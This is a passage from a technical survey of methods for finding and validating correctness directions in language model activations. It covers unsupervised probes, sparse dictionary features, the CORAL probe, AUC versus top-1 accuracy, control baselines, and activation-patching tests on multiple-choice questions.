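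The method does better on carefully constructed differences between activations. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wrote each yes-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The two versions are almost identical except that one is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the word, they subtracted the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation and did the same for "No". They then took the first principal component of the differences between paired activations.

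Their main method, contrast-consistent search, uses the logic of the pairs. A probe p(x) = σ(w · x + b) gives each version a probability of being true, and w and b minimise the average of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

where x⁺ is the activation for "Yes" and x⁻ the activation for "No". The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second rules out the trivial solution of 0.5 for both. Over ten datasets and five models, average accuracy was 71.2% with this method and 70.1% with the principal component. Asking the models directly gave 67.2% after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%.

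A method that needs no labels is attractive for questions whose answers nobody knows, but properties other than truth can also fit the formula. *Truth-value judgment in language models* shows this for a linear probe, where the first term requires w · x⁺ to be the opposite of w · x⁻ and the confidence depends only on the length of w. Any feature that takes opposite values in the two versions can meet that requirement. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also warns that the method may find a prominent feature other than the intended knowledge.

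Zancaneli, Hernández and Pfeffer, in *Adapting the Contrast-Consistent Search Method to Multiclass Classification*, extended the formula to several options. They made one copy of the prompt for each option, ending with a statement that this option was correct, and normalised the activations separately for each answer letter. With p₁ to pₙ as the probe's outputs for the n copies, their formula is

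[1 − (p₁ + … + pₙ)]² + [p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ]²

The first term is zero when the outputs add up to 1, and the second is zero when each output is either 0 or 1. Both terms are zero only when the probe assigns 1 to exactly one option and 0 to the rest.

The extension to four options has the advantage of determining which end of w means "true". With two options, swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the first term unchanged, so the original method cannot determine this, and Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. With four options, the swap would turn one high output and three low ones into three high and one low, so the total would be 3 instead of 1.

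However, most accuracies were close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best in Zancaneli and colleagues' tables was 36.2%, after they had tuned several settings. The abstract reports 43.6%, but in the tables that figure is for logistic regression, which uses labels. The models were small and fairly weak, so there may have been little signal to find. Even with labels, logistic regression averaged only 27% on GPT-2. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) also reports that contrast-consistent search does worse on general multiple-choice tasks than on true binary ones.

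A related method asks the probe to rank several items. Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, used it for tasks such as ordering countries by size. One of their formulas requires the scores of any two items to differ by at least some margin m, without specifying which should be higher:

min{max(0, s_A − s_B + m), max(0, s_B − s_A + m)}

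Their probes ranked items better than prompting did on two small models, and at least as well on a 7-billion-parameter model. The formula is less suited to multiple-choice questions because it also pushes apart the scores of two incorrect options, which may be equally wrong. It also does not determine the sign of w. For ordinary exam questions with an answer key, there is little reason to fit the direction without labels.

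### Features from a sparse dictionary

A sparse dictionary offers ready-made candidates for w. The usual way to learn one is with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation z as a list of mostly zero feature values f and then reconstructs z from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc z + b_enc)

ẑ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

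‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σⱼ |fⱼ| ‖dⱼ‖

Here dⱼ is column j of W_dec, the direction that feature j adds to the reconstruction. The researcher uses the correctness labels only afterwards, to find features whose values are higher on correct options. These features are easier to interpret because the researcher can look at other texts where a feature is active and check whether it concerns correctness or something like length.

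Goel and colleagues relied on one such correct-answer feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, had less success with dictionary features. They trained dictionaries with 4, 8 and 16 times as many features as the activation has entries, and selected 300 features, partly by how strongly each correlated with the error in the model's probability for an option. Removing one feature at a time hardly changed the model's accuracy or the match between its confidence and its accuracy. Adding the 128 most helpful features at once lowered accuracy by 0.12 percentage points.

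They also tried the method from *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026), which steers every layer with one correlated feature. It left DeepSeek-7B-Chat's accuracy at 51%, the same as without steering.

These results do not rule out a useful correct-answer feature. Miao and colleagues selected features that correlate with the model's errors, so they would tend to miss one that tracks the answer the model already gives. Their ablations also measured each feature's effect on the output, but a feature can indicate correctness well even if removing it alone has little effect.

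### CORAL: a nonlinear probe on averaged tokens

The main method of Miao and colleagues, CORAL, replaces the single direction with a small neural network. Its target combines the answer key with the model's own probabilities. If the model gives option j the probability pⱼ, the target is

rⱼ = yⱼ − pⱼ

where yⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The target is positive when the model is underconfident in the correct option and negative when it gives probability to a wrong one. On a question that the model answers correctly with near certainty, every target is close to zero. The training signal comes mainly from questions where the model is wrong or unsure, which are also the questions that separate the answer key from the model's answer.

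Miao and colleagues ran the model once for each option, giving it the question followed by that option as the answer. They averaged one layer's activations over the option's tokens and rescaled each entry to mean 0 and variance 1. They then trained a network with four hidden layers to predict r, penalizing large weights (weight decay) and large predictions to limit overfitting.

CORAL then uses the predictions to correct the model's probabilities. It subtracts the question's average prediction from each prediction, adds the result to pⱼ, sets any negative values to zero and rescales the four numbers to add up to one. Suppose the model gives options A to D the probabilities 0.20, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.05, so it would choose B. If the predictions are −0.05, −0.15, 0.20 and 0, the new probabilities are 0.15, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.05, and the choice changes to C. Miao and colleagues call this steering,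 but it changes only the final probabilities and not the activations, so CORAL's gains are not evidence that the model itself uses the signal.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with ordinary prompting that includes a few worked examples and then with CORAL. RACE tests reading comprehension, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

| Benchmark | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
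|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.3 → 64.2 | 73.2 → 74.2 | 50.8 → 54.0 |
| RACE | 61.4 → 74.9 | 58.4 → 71.0 | 55.7 → 73.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.7 → 74.4 | 84.7 → 85.0 | 70.5 → 72.2 |

The abstract reports an average relative improvement of 10%. The average gain in the table is 5.9 percentage points, most of it from RACE. CORAL also roughly halved the average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy.

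Some of the gains carried over to four benchmarks that the probe had not been trained on, where the average gain was 7.6 points. The gain was largest on OpenBookQA, a science test, at 13 to 16 points, and smallest on a set of mathematics questions, at 1 to 4 points.

The nonlinear network seems to have helped little. Miao and colleagues report that networks with one to three hidden layers did 0.5% to 0.75% worse than linear probes, and that making them deeper did not help. A linear probe would be simpler and would also give a direction w to use in later experiments.

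They conclude that information about correctness is distributed across the activation. When they fitted a linear probe to only the first k principal components, its predictions were still improving at k = 100. This is compatible with a single correctness direction, because a linear probe on 100 components is still one vector w. The result shows only that w is not confined to the few directions along which activations vary most.

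## Testing the direction on new questions

A probe can fit its training questions by accident, so the evidence for a correctness direction has to come from other questions. The test set should contain whole questions rather than individual options, because the four options of a question share a prompt and a topic. If three of them are in the training set, the fourth is not really new.

This leak can lower the result when every question has exactly one correct option. If the held-out option is correct, all three training options have the label 0, whereas if it is incorrect, one of them has the label 1. A probe that memorises each question's average label will therefore tend to score held-out correct options too low. The leak inflates the result when the share of correct cases differs between questions, as with repeated attempts at programming problems, because most attempts at an easy problem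 pass.

Keeping all of a question's answer choices on the same side of the split, as Wong and colleagues did, avoids both errors. Miglani and colleagues likewise kept all attempts at a problem in the same fold. Near-duplicates, such as two questions about the same fact with different wrong options, also belong together.

Error bars also need to be calculated by question. A test set of 236 questions contains 944 options but only 236 independent cases, so a top-1 accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. Resampling whole questions gives a confidence interval for the AUC.

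### Why AUC and top-1 accuracy can disagree

With one correct option for every three incorrect ones, a classifier that calls every option incorrect is right 75% of the time, so accuracy alone can make a classifier look better than it is. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026) divided activation space into 128 regions and predicted from the region alone whether an answer was correct. On ARC-Challenge, the harder companion to ARC-Easy, the accuracy was 81.2%, only 6.2 points better than always answering "incorrect".

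AUC does not have this problem. It compares every correct option with every incorrect one and gives half credit for ties, so a constant score gets 0.5 whatever the ratio of correct to incorrect options. Top-1 accuracy also avoids the problem, provided the code handles ties. A function that returns the first maximum will choose option A whenever all four scores are equal, so a constant score's accuracy will be the share of questions whose answer is A.

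The two measures can still disagree, as in this example with two questions.

| | Score of the correct option | Scores of the incorrect options |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |
| Question 2 | 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 |

The correct option scores highest in both questions, so top-1 accuracy is 100%. The pooled AUC compares each of the two correct options with all six incorrect ones, which makes 12 pairs. The correct option's score of 0.9 is above all six incorrect scores, but the other correct option's score of 0.3 is above only the three in its own question. The AUC is therefore 9/12, or 0.75.

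Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that explains the gap:

AUC_pooled = λ · AUC_within + (1 − λ) · AUC_between

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both options come from the same question. In the example, λ is 1/2, the AUC within questions is 1 and the AUC between questions is 0.5. If N questions each have one correct option and all have the same number of incorrect options, λ is 1/N. For a test set of 236 questions, λ is about 0.4%, so almost all the comparisons in the pooled AUC are between options from different questions.

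AUC can also be higher than top-1 accuracy, because the correct option must score higher than all three incorrect options to count as a top-1 success. If all scores are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an AUC of 0.80 corresponds to a top-1 accuracy of about 61%, and an AUC of 0.90 to about 78%.

Top-1 accuracy matters more if the direction is used to pick one option per question, and pooled AUC matters more if it is used to flag options with a single threshold across all questions. Miglani and colleagues report AUC within each problem, averaged over problems. For multiple-choice questions, this is the average share of incorrect options that the correct one outscores. It is 1.0 in the example above, and is worth reporting alongside the other two measures.

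In studies of written answers, a pooled AUC can be high only because some questions are easier than others. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* with ten answers to each of two questions. For the first question, nine answers are correct and all ten score 1. For the second, one answer is correct and all ten score 0. The pooled AUC is 0.9, but the AUC within each question is 0.5.

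Bulut closely reconstructed a published probe that predicts from the first four tokens of a solution whether the solution will be correct. The reconstructed probe had a pooled AUC of 0.849, but among attempts at the same problem its AUC was 0.496, no better than chance.

This kind of inflation does not occur in standard multiple-choice data. If every question contributes one correct and three incorrect options, a score that depends only on the question has the same distribution over correct and incorrect options, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. Inflation can occur if a researcher keeps only one option per question, such as the one the model chose.

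### How well the per-option probes did

Wong and colleagues used AUC as their main measure and top-1 accuracy to check the ranking within each question. On held-out ARC-Easy questions, both measures were low in the early layers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, rose through the middle layers and stayed high through the final layers.

This pattern is mild evidence against the simplest explanations. A model could compute an option's length or position in the list within a few layers, so a probe that relied on either would probably do well in early layers. Computing whether an option answers a science question should take more layers, but so should computing whether it is loosely related to the question. Related options are more often correct, so the probe could be relying on relatedness instead.

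The late layers are interesting because Wong and colleagues saw correct and incorrect options separate in plots of intermediate layers. They suggest that late layers may reorganise the signal into something closer to a decision. The signal would then account for less of the variation between activations but still be easy for a probe to find.

They then used the ARC-Easy direction, unchanged, to score the options in the 100 colour-copying questions. AUC and top-1 accuracy both reached 1.0 at layers 12 to 27 in Llama and layers 20 to 35 in Qwen. An AUC of 1.0 means each of the 100 correct options outscored each of the 300 incorrect ones, so a single threshold would have separated correct from incorrect options across all the questions. With 100 questions and no errors, the true top-1 error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

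### What the transfer to colour copying shows

The transfer rules out several explanations. Colour names differ little in length, and a preference for one position in the list would choose correctly every time only if the answer were always there. A direction that only tracked what correct science answers sound like would have no basis for favouring "white" over "grey", "black" or "brown", since the words alone give little indication of which is correct. The score must therefore depend on how the option relates to the question.

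However, each question names the right colour, so a direction that detected repeated words would also score 1.0. Wong and colleagues trained on ARC-Easy to reduce the risk that the probe would learn this kind of overlap. ARC-Easy is a weak safeguard, because ARC-Challenge contains the questions that simple retrieval methods got wrong and ARC-Easy contains the rest. The correct option in an ARC-Easy question may therefore often share words with the question or be closely associated with it.

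Adding a second colour to the colour questions would help distinguish whether the direction tracks correctness or repetition of words in the question. For example, the question could be "This object is white. The box next to it is grey. What color is this object?" Both colours appear in the question, but only "white" is correct. "White" should score well above "grey" if the direction tracks correctness, and about the same if it tracks repetition.

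Results on other benchmarks suggest that perfect transfer is unusual. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, giving the model each candidate answer in a separate prompt. A probe trained on ARC-Easy chose the correct answer for 84.6% of ARC-Easy questions, 66.2% of ARC-Challenge questions and 48.5% of MMLU questions. It averaged 64.0% over seven benchmarks it was not trained on. A probe trained on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, fell from 86.4% on HellaSwag to 27.1% on MMLU, barely better than guessing. The comparison with Wong and colleagues is loose because the model was not given the options in a list here, but their perfect score on colours is probably due partly to how easy the colour questions are.

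### Controls and signs of trouble

Each control below tests a different way for a direction to score well without tracking correctness.

| Control | Procedure | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Call one random option per question "correct", then refit and retest | AUC clearly above 0.5: a leak between training and test sets, or an uncorrected choice of the best layer |
| Random directions | Score the options along many random vectors | Some random vectors do nearly as well as w |
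| Untrained model | Refit on the same architecture with random weights | AUC close to that of the trained model |
| Word overlap | Choose the option that shares the most words with the question | This rule nearly matches w, or w fails when a wrong option has more overlap |
| Option length | Choose the longest option, then the shortest | Either rule beats guessing, and w fails when the correct option has an ordinary length |
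| Position | Reorder the options and report accuracy for each place | Accuracy depends heavily on the place of the correct option |
| No correct option | Replace the correct option with another wrong one | Option D scores high by elimination |
| Question removed | Keep the options and delete the question | Top-1 accuracy stays well above 25% |
| Question swapped | Keep the options and ask a question with a different answer | The same option stays on top |

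Shuffled labels are the easiest control to pass. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes assigned one of three labels to the evidence in a prompt and were right 69% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. After the labels were shuffled, average accuracy was 33.2%, which is chance. The probes therefore did not succeed by fitting arbitrary labels, but they may still have relied on length, wording or position, because shuffling also breaks any link between these features and the labels.

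Random directions have a similar limit. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) draws unit vectors uniformly at random and reports the highest result over several draws as a cautious baseline. The sign of a random vector is arbitrary, so an AUC of 0.35 shows as much separation as one of 0.65. If many random vectors separate the options, correctness must correlate with some large difference between activations, such as their overall size.

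*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) used an untrained model to check whether probes could create a truth direction by themselves. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe reached an AUC of 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B's trained weights and between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights. The separation evidently depends on something the model learned in training, but that could still be word association.

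Baselines that use only the text are harder to beat. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared its probes with shuffled labels, random projections and a classifier that saw only the words of the scenario. The probes consistently beat the shuffled labels in five models, but they beat the text classifier across most layers in only three. In Kirin's test on pairs of answers to the same question, a simple word-frequency classifier chose the correct answer in 76% of 237 pairs, compared with 71% for the probe on activations.

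If a text baseline matches the probe's accuracy, that accuracy is no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond the text cue, though the match doesn't prove that the probe uses the cue. It is more informative to compare the two on questions where they should disagree if the probe detects correctness. For word overlap, these are questions in which a wrong option repeats the question's words and the correct option doesn't.

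Answer length can be a very strong cue to correctness. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* found that choosing the shorter of two answers was right for 88.8% of items in TriviaQA and 95.9% in HaluEval, and excluded both datasets. On ARC-Easy, choosing the shortest option was right only 10.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The paper treats scores below chance as a pass, which is too lenient because correct options may tend to be longer, and a probe could exploit that just as well. The low score could also come from ties, which the paper's measure counts as failures. Testing the longest option as well would help distinguish between these explanations.

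The control with no correct option checks whether option D scores high by elimination. In the example prompt, "carbon dioxide" can be replaced with "helium". A direction that tracks whether each option is correct should then give all four low scores, while one that relies on elimination should give "nitrogen" a high score.

### Answering from the options alone

Language models are surprisingly good at answering multiple-choice questions without seeing the question, so removing it is a useful control. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option from the options alone, then tested it on held-out items.

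| Benchmark | Accuracy without the question | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |
| HellaSwag | 87% | 25% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |

These figures are lower bounds on how much the options alone reveal about the answer, since a better classifier might find more. MMLU-Pro expands MMLU's four options to ten by adding wrong options written by a language model, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that such options make the correct one easier to spot. Like their classifier, a probe trained on thousands of labelled options could learn to recognise the style of correct options without using the question.

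This changes how impressive a score is. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring a probe against a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a direction reaches 60% top-1 accuracy on MMLU. That is 47% of the way from guessing (25%) to perfect accuracy, but only 34% of the way from the 39% that Chandak and colleagues reached. Garg re-examined four well-known sets of claims about what language models represent, including truth. Some held up against a baseline computed from the text, but the text largely explained others.

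A model that picks the right option without seeing the question may be using knowledge and inference as well as superficial cues. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks. All 12 did better than guessing, and GPT-5's accuracy on ARC was 55.7%. The researchers then read 180 pieces of written reasoning from three of the models. Some of it relied on shallow cues, such as choosing "1.5" because it was the messiest number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed the missing question and answered that. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original in meaning 83% of the time when the model chose the right option, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong one. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model chose, although the reasoning in this study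 passed the three standard checks the researchers applied.

A direction might also pick up on familiarity with the answer if the model met the question in training. *From Small to Large* (2026) showed models only the four options of medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models recovered about 25% of the questions. Testing the direction on questions written after the model's training data ended avoids this problem.

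A correctness direction can be good even if it still works without the question. In the example prompt, a model might guess that the missing question is about photosynthesis and represent "carbon dioxide" as the likely answer, and a good direction should pick that up. If the direction is much more accurate than the model's own choice of letter when the model also sees only the options, the probe has probably learned cues that the model doesn't use to answer.

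It also helps to report accuracy separately for questions the model can answer from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that models given the full prompt score much higher on these questions than on others, so a high average may depend heavily on them.

Swapping the question is a cleaner test. With the same four gases, one can ask "Which gas makes up most of the air?", which makes nitrogen correct. A direction that relies only on the options' length, wording or order would still give the same option the top score, so if the top score moves from C to D, the direction is using the question. This control requires writing at least two questions with different answers for each set of options, but it deals with most cues in the options at once. Word overlap between the question and the options still needs a separate check.

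### Predicting whether the model will get the question right

Researchers also use "correctness direction" to mean a direction that predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for such a direction in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They read the activation at the last token of an open-ended question, before the model wrote anything, and then graded the answer. The direction was the difference between the mean activation on questions the model got right and the mean on questions it got wrong. They avoided multiple-choice questions because a lucky guess would count as correct.

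They fitted the direction on general trivia and tested it on several kinds of question. The table gives the range of AUC across the six models. The baseline predicts success from a separate model's embedding of the question's text.

| Test questions | Direction | Text baseline |
|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
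| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the text baseline did better than the direction in five of the six models. Tests on trivia alone would have given little reason to think that the activations contained anything beyond the difficulty visible in the question. The direction did better on new kinds of question, where the text baseline lost most of its accuracy. Some models answered "I don't know" without being told they could, and those questions had the lowest scores along the direction. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction could equally represent confidence.

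The exception is GSM8K, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, on which the direction predicted success barely better than chance. The activations still contain some useful signal. Classifiers fitted on GSM8K itself were right about 65% to 67% of the time, compared with about 50% for those fitted on trivia. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may have different directions. Another possibility is that success on these problems depends on steps that the model hasn't taken yet, whereas a model that knows which country a city is in may already have retrieved the answer by the end of the question.

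In the example prompt, this kind of direction would give one score at position 13, before the first option. The score might indicate whether the model is likely to choose correctly, but it could not identify the correct option, and using it to score the options would give an AUC of 0.5. An option-level direction can give carbon dioxide a higher score than nitrogen, but this does not show whether the model will choose carbon dioxide. The gap between the two highest option scores might predict the model's choice, but Wong and colleagues did not test this.

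### Transfer to other tasks and instructions

A direction that works on new questions of one type may fail on another type. Poulis and colleagues tested this on true and false statements from tasks that require different amounts of work. Their factual tasks range from single facts about cities to statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. Their arithmetic tasks are equations with one, two or three operations. The researchers trained a probe on each task and tested it on the others. The results below come from layer 25 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

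Directions for single facts also worked on negated facts and on pairs of facts joined by "and". More surprisingly, a direction trained on one-step arithmetic separated true from false statements in these factual tasks with an average AUC of 0.96. This is good evidence that the direction captures something shared by different kinds of truth, since equations and sentences about cities have almost no words in common.

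Probes transferred poorly to harder tasks. A probe trained on counting over two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on counting over five. A probe trained on the five-city task reached 0.82, so the activations did contain a signal for the harder task, but along a different direction. The drop appeared as soon as the list had three cities. With two, a model can check both facts without counting. The same boundary between simple facts and counting appeared in all four models tested, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters. Probes trained on two-step equations also stayed below 0.65 on three-step ones.

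ARC-Easy and colour copying are both at the easy end of this range, since many of their questions need only one fact or one comparison. Transfer between them is therefore weak evidence that a direction will work on harder questions such as "How many of these gases contain oxygen?", and a researcher who plans to use a direction on such questions should test it on them.

Poulis and colleagues also tested the effect of instructions by comparing plain statements with prompts that put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the directions from the two formats were almost orthogonal in some layers, and a probe trained on plain statements was much less accurate on the instructed prompts in some layers. But the instructions sometimes helped directions transfer between tasks. With them, the direction from one-step arithmetic reached an average AUC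 of 1.0 on the simple factual tasks.

This may be less of a problem for directions read at the end of an option. When Poulis and colleagues kept the opening question but removed "Answer:", so that the probe read the statement's full stop, the directions were again closely aligned with those from plain statements. Most of the change seems to come from the words after the statement. The causal mask prevents words after an option's delimiter from affecting the activation there. Instructions before the options can still affect it, so it is worth testing a direction with more than one opening instruction.

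## Testing cause by editing the correctness score

A direction can rank the options of new questions perfectly and still have no influence on the model's answers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that shows how. It turns an input x into three internal numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and then outputs

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

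A probe can read x perfectly from h₁, but changing h₁ never changes the output because the weight on h₁ is zero. The correctness score at the end of an option could also be unused, or the model might use it only to predict something other than the answer letter.

We can test whether the correctness score affects the model's answer by changing the score and seeing whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the score may still matter, because the model could have a second copy of the signal elsewhere, such as at the option's last word.

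### Activation patching and faithfulness

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching with prompts about Chicago and Toronto. This method copies activations from a run on a clean prompt into a run on a counterfactual (also called corrupted) prompt with a different answer. If the output moves towards the clean answer, the copied activations affect the answer.

Wong and colleagues used two kinds of counterfactual prompt. One swaps the correct option's label with another label, and the other swaps its content. For the example question, they could look like this:

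| Place in the list | Clean prompt | Labels moved | Contents moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (A) oxygen | (A) oxygen | (A) oxygen |
| 2 | (B) carbon monoxide | (C) carbon monoxide | (B) carbon dioxide |
| 3 | (C) carbon dioxide | (B) carbon dioxide | (C) carbon monoxide |
| 4 | (D) nitrogen | (D) nitrogen | (D) nitrogen |
| Correct letter | C | B | B |

They then measured the logit of the clean answer's letter, here "C". A logit is the number a model assigns to a possible next token before the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. Their measure, called faithfulness, is the share of the lost logit that the patch restores:

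faithfulness = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_corrupt) / (ℓ_clean − ℓ_corrupt)

Suppose the logit of "C" is 8 in the clean run, 2 in the corrupted run and 7.2 in the patched run. Faithfulness is (7.2 − 2) / (8 − 2), or about 0.87. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect on this logit, and 1 means it restored the clean value. Negative values mean the patch pushed the logit further from the clean value.

The faithfulness ratio uses only one letter's logit, so it can be high even when the answer has not changed. If the logit of "B" is still 7.5 after the patch, the model still answers "B". Calculating the ratio from the difference between the "C" and "B" logits avoids this problem. Suppose the logit of "B" was 2 in the clean run and 8 in the corrupted run. The difference between "C" and "B" is then 6 in the clean run, −6 in the corrupted run and −0.3 in the patched run, so the ratio is 5.7/12, or about 0.48.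 Reporting how often the answer changes also helps.

Averaging the faithfulness ratio over prompts, as Wong and colleagues did, can give too much weight to prompts whose clean and corrupted logits are close. If the clean logit is 2.1 and the corrupted logit is 2.0, a patch that raises the logit to 2.5 has a faithfulness of 5.

### Copying only the score

Pasting in a whole activation also copies information about the option's wording, label and place in the list. To test the correctness score alone, the researcher adds a multiple of w to the counterfactual activation h_corrupt, choosing the multiple a so that the new score equals the clean one. Since w has length one,

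w · (h_corrupt + a w) = s_corrupt + a

Setting this equal to s_clean gives a = s_clean − s_corrupt, so the edited activation is

h_patched = h_corrupt + (s_clean − s_corrupt) w

This is the smallest edit that produces the clean score. Any other edit that does so equals this one plus a component perpendicular to w, which makes it longer. A trained probe's weight vector rarely has length one, so it needs rescaling first.

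The invented numbers from earlier show that the edit changes the activation only along w. With w = (0.6, 0, 0.8), suppose the counterfactual prompt has carbon monoxide as option C, with activation (0, −2, 1) and a score of 0.8. The score at option C in the clean run was 3.4, so the edit adds 2.6 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) to the activation. The result is (1.56, −2, 3.08), which has a score of 3.4. The second entry is still −2, so any information it contains about the wording is intact.

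### Matching options by label or by content

The counterfactual prompt rearranges the options, so the clean scores can be matched to them either by label or by content. Matching by label copies the score of the clean option C to whatever option is now labelled C. Matching by content copies the score of "carbon dioxide" to "carbon dioxide", whatever its label is now. Wong and colleagues tried both at the newlines, editing the scores of the correct option and the option it had been swapped with.

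The table gives the faithfulness they found, first for editing the score alone and then for replacing the whole activation.

| Edit | Matching | Llama, labels moved | Llama, contents moved | Qwen, labels moved | Qwen, contents moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | By label | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Score only | By content | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Whole activation | By label | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
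| Whole activation | By content | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The first row is good evidence that the activation along w affects the answer. In Llama, changing one coordinate at each of two newlines restored most of the clean logit. The effect in Qwen was about half as large. Wong and colleagues caution that a single direction may be too narrow if a model spreads its evaluation of an option over several dimensions, so Qwen's lower figures don't show that it relies less on such evaluations.

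Matching by label copies a score to the same place in the list when the contents move, and to a different place when the labels move. The edit worked in both cases, so an option's place in the list does not explain the effect.

### Is the score tied to the label?

The edit works when matched by label but not when matched by content. Wong and colleagues therefore describe the newline activation as a mixture of detailed information about the content and a simpler component tied to the label. They suggest that this component may help later attention connect the winning option to its letter.

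However, the pattern would be the same if w tracked only whether an option is correct. The table shows what each edit would then do in the prompt with the contents moved.

| Matching | Option edited | Its score before the edit | Score copied from the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| By label | (C) carbon monoxide | Low | High, from (C) carbon dioxide |
| By label | (B) carbon dioxide | High | Low, from (B) carbon monoxide |
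| By content | (B) carbon dioxide | High | High, from (C) carbon dioxide |
| By content | (C) carbon monoxide | Low | Low, from (B) carbon monoxide |

Carbon dioxide is the correct answer in both prompts, so matching by content replaces a high score with another high score. The edit changes almost nothing and should have a faithfulness near zero. Makelov and colleagues note that patching along a direction has no effect when the two runs have nearly equal projections onto it. Matching by label instead makes carbon monoxide look correct and carbon dioxide look incorrect, which should push the model towards "C".

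The results are also evidence against one version of the label reading, in which the coordinate stores the letter itself. If it did, matching by label would replace the value for "C" with an identical value and change nothing, while matching by content would copy in the letter from the clean prompt and push the model towards "C". The score edits show the opposite pattern. The letter is probably stored elsewhere in the newline activation, because replacing the whole activation works when matched by content, with a faithfulness of 0.70 to 1.02.

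The −0.28 in Llama is harder to explain if the score represents only correctness. The score at the correct option may have been systematically higher in the clean prompts than in the counterfactual ones, perhaps because of the option's place in the list. Matching by content would then strengthen the counterfactual answer, "B", relative to "C". Reporting the average of s_clean − s_corrupt for each kind of matching would test this explanation.

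An experiment can separate the two readings only if it changes whether a given content is correct, for example by changing the question and the labels together. The clean prompt could be the original, with carbon dioxide as option C. The counterfactual prompt could ask "Which gas makes up most of the air?", which makes nitrogen correct, and label carbon dioxide B. Matching by content would then copy a high score to carbon dioxide, which had a low one, and a low score to nitrogen. If w tracks correctness, the model should answer "B", carbon dioxide's new label. If the coordinate works only in combination with the original label, the model should move towards "C" or stay with nitrogen. The experiment needs to record the logits of all four letters, because faithfulness for "C" alone would miss a switch to "B".

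An even simpler test needs no second prompt. The researcher puts the labels in random order and raises the correctness score at each option in turn, by the same amount each time. The researcher then checks whether the model becomes more likely to choose the edited option, whatever its label.

Neither test can distinguish a signal that means "this option is correct" from one that means "choose this option". Adding "Reply with an incorrect option" after the list could separate the two. Because of the causal mask, this instruction can't affect the newline activations. Raising the score for oxygen should then make the model less likely to choose oxygen if the score means "correct", and more likely if it means "choose this". This works only if the model can reliably follow the instruction.

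### When one direction does more than the whole activation

In Llama with the contents moved and options matched by label, editing the score alone had a faithfulness of 0.75, compared with 0.18 for replacing the whole activation, even though the whole activation includes the score. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains that, for small changes, the effects of patching parts of an activation that are at right angles to one another add up to the effect of patching all of it. On this approximation, the rest of the activation contributed 0.18 − 0.75 = −0.57, pushing the model away from the clean answer.

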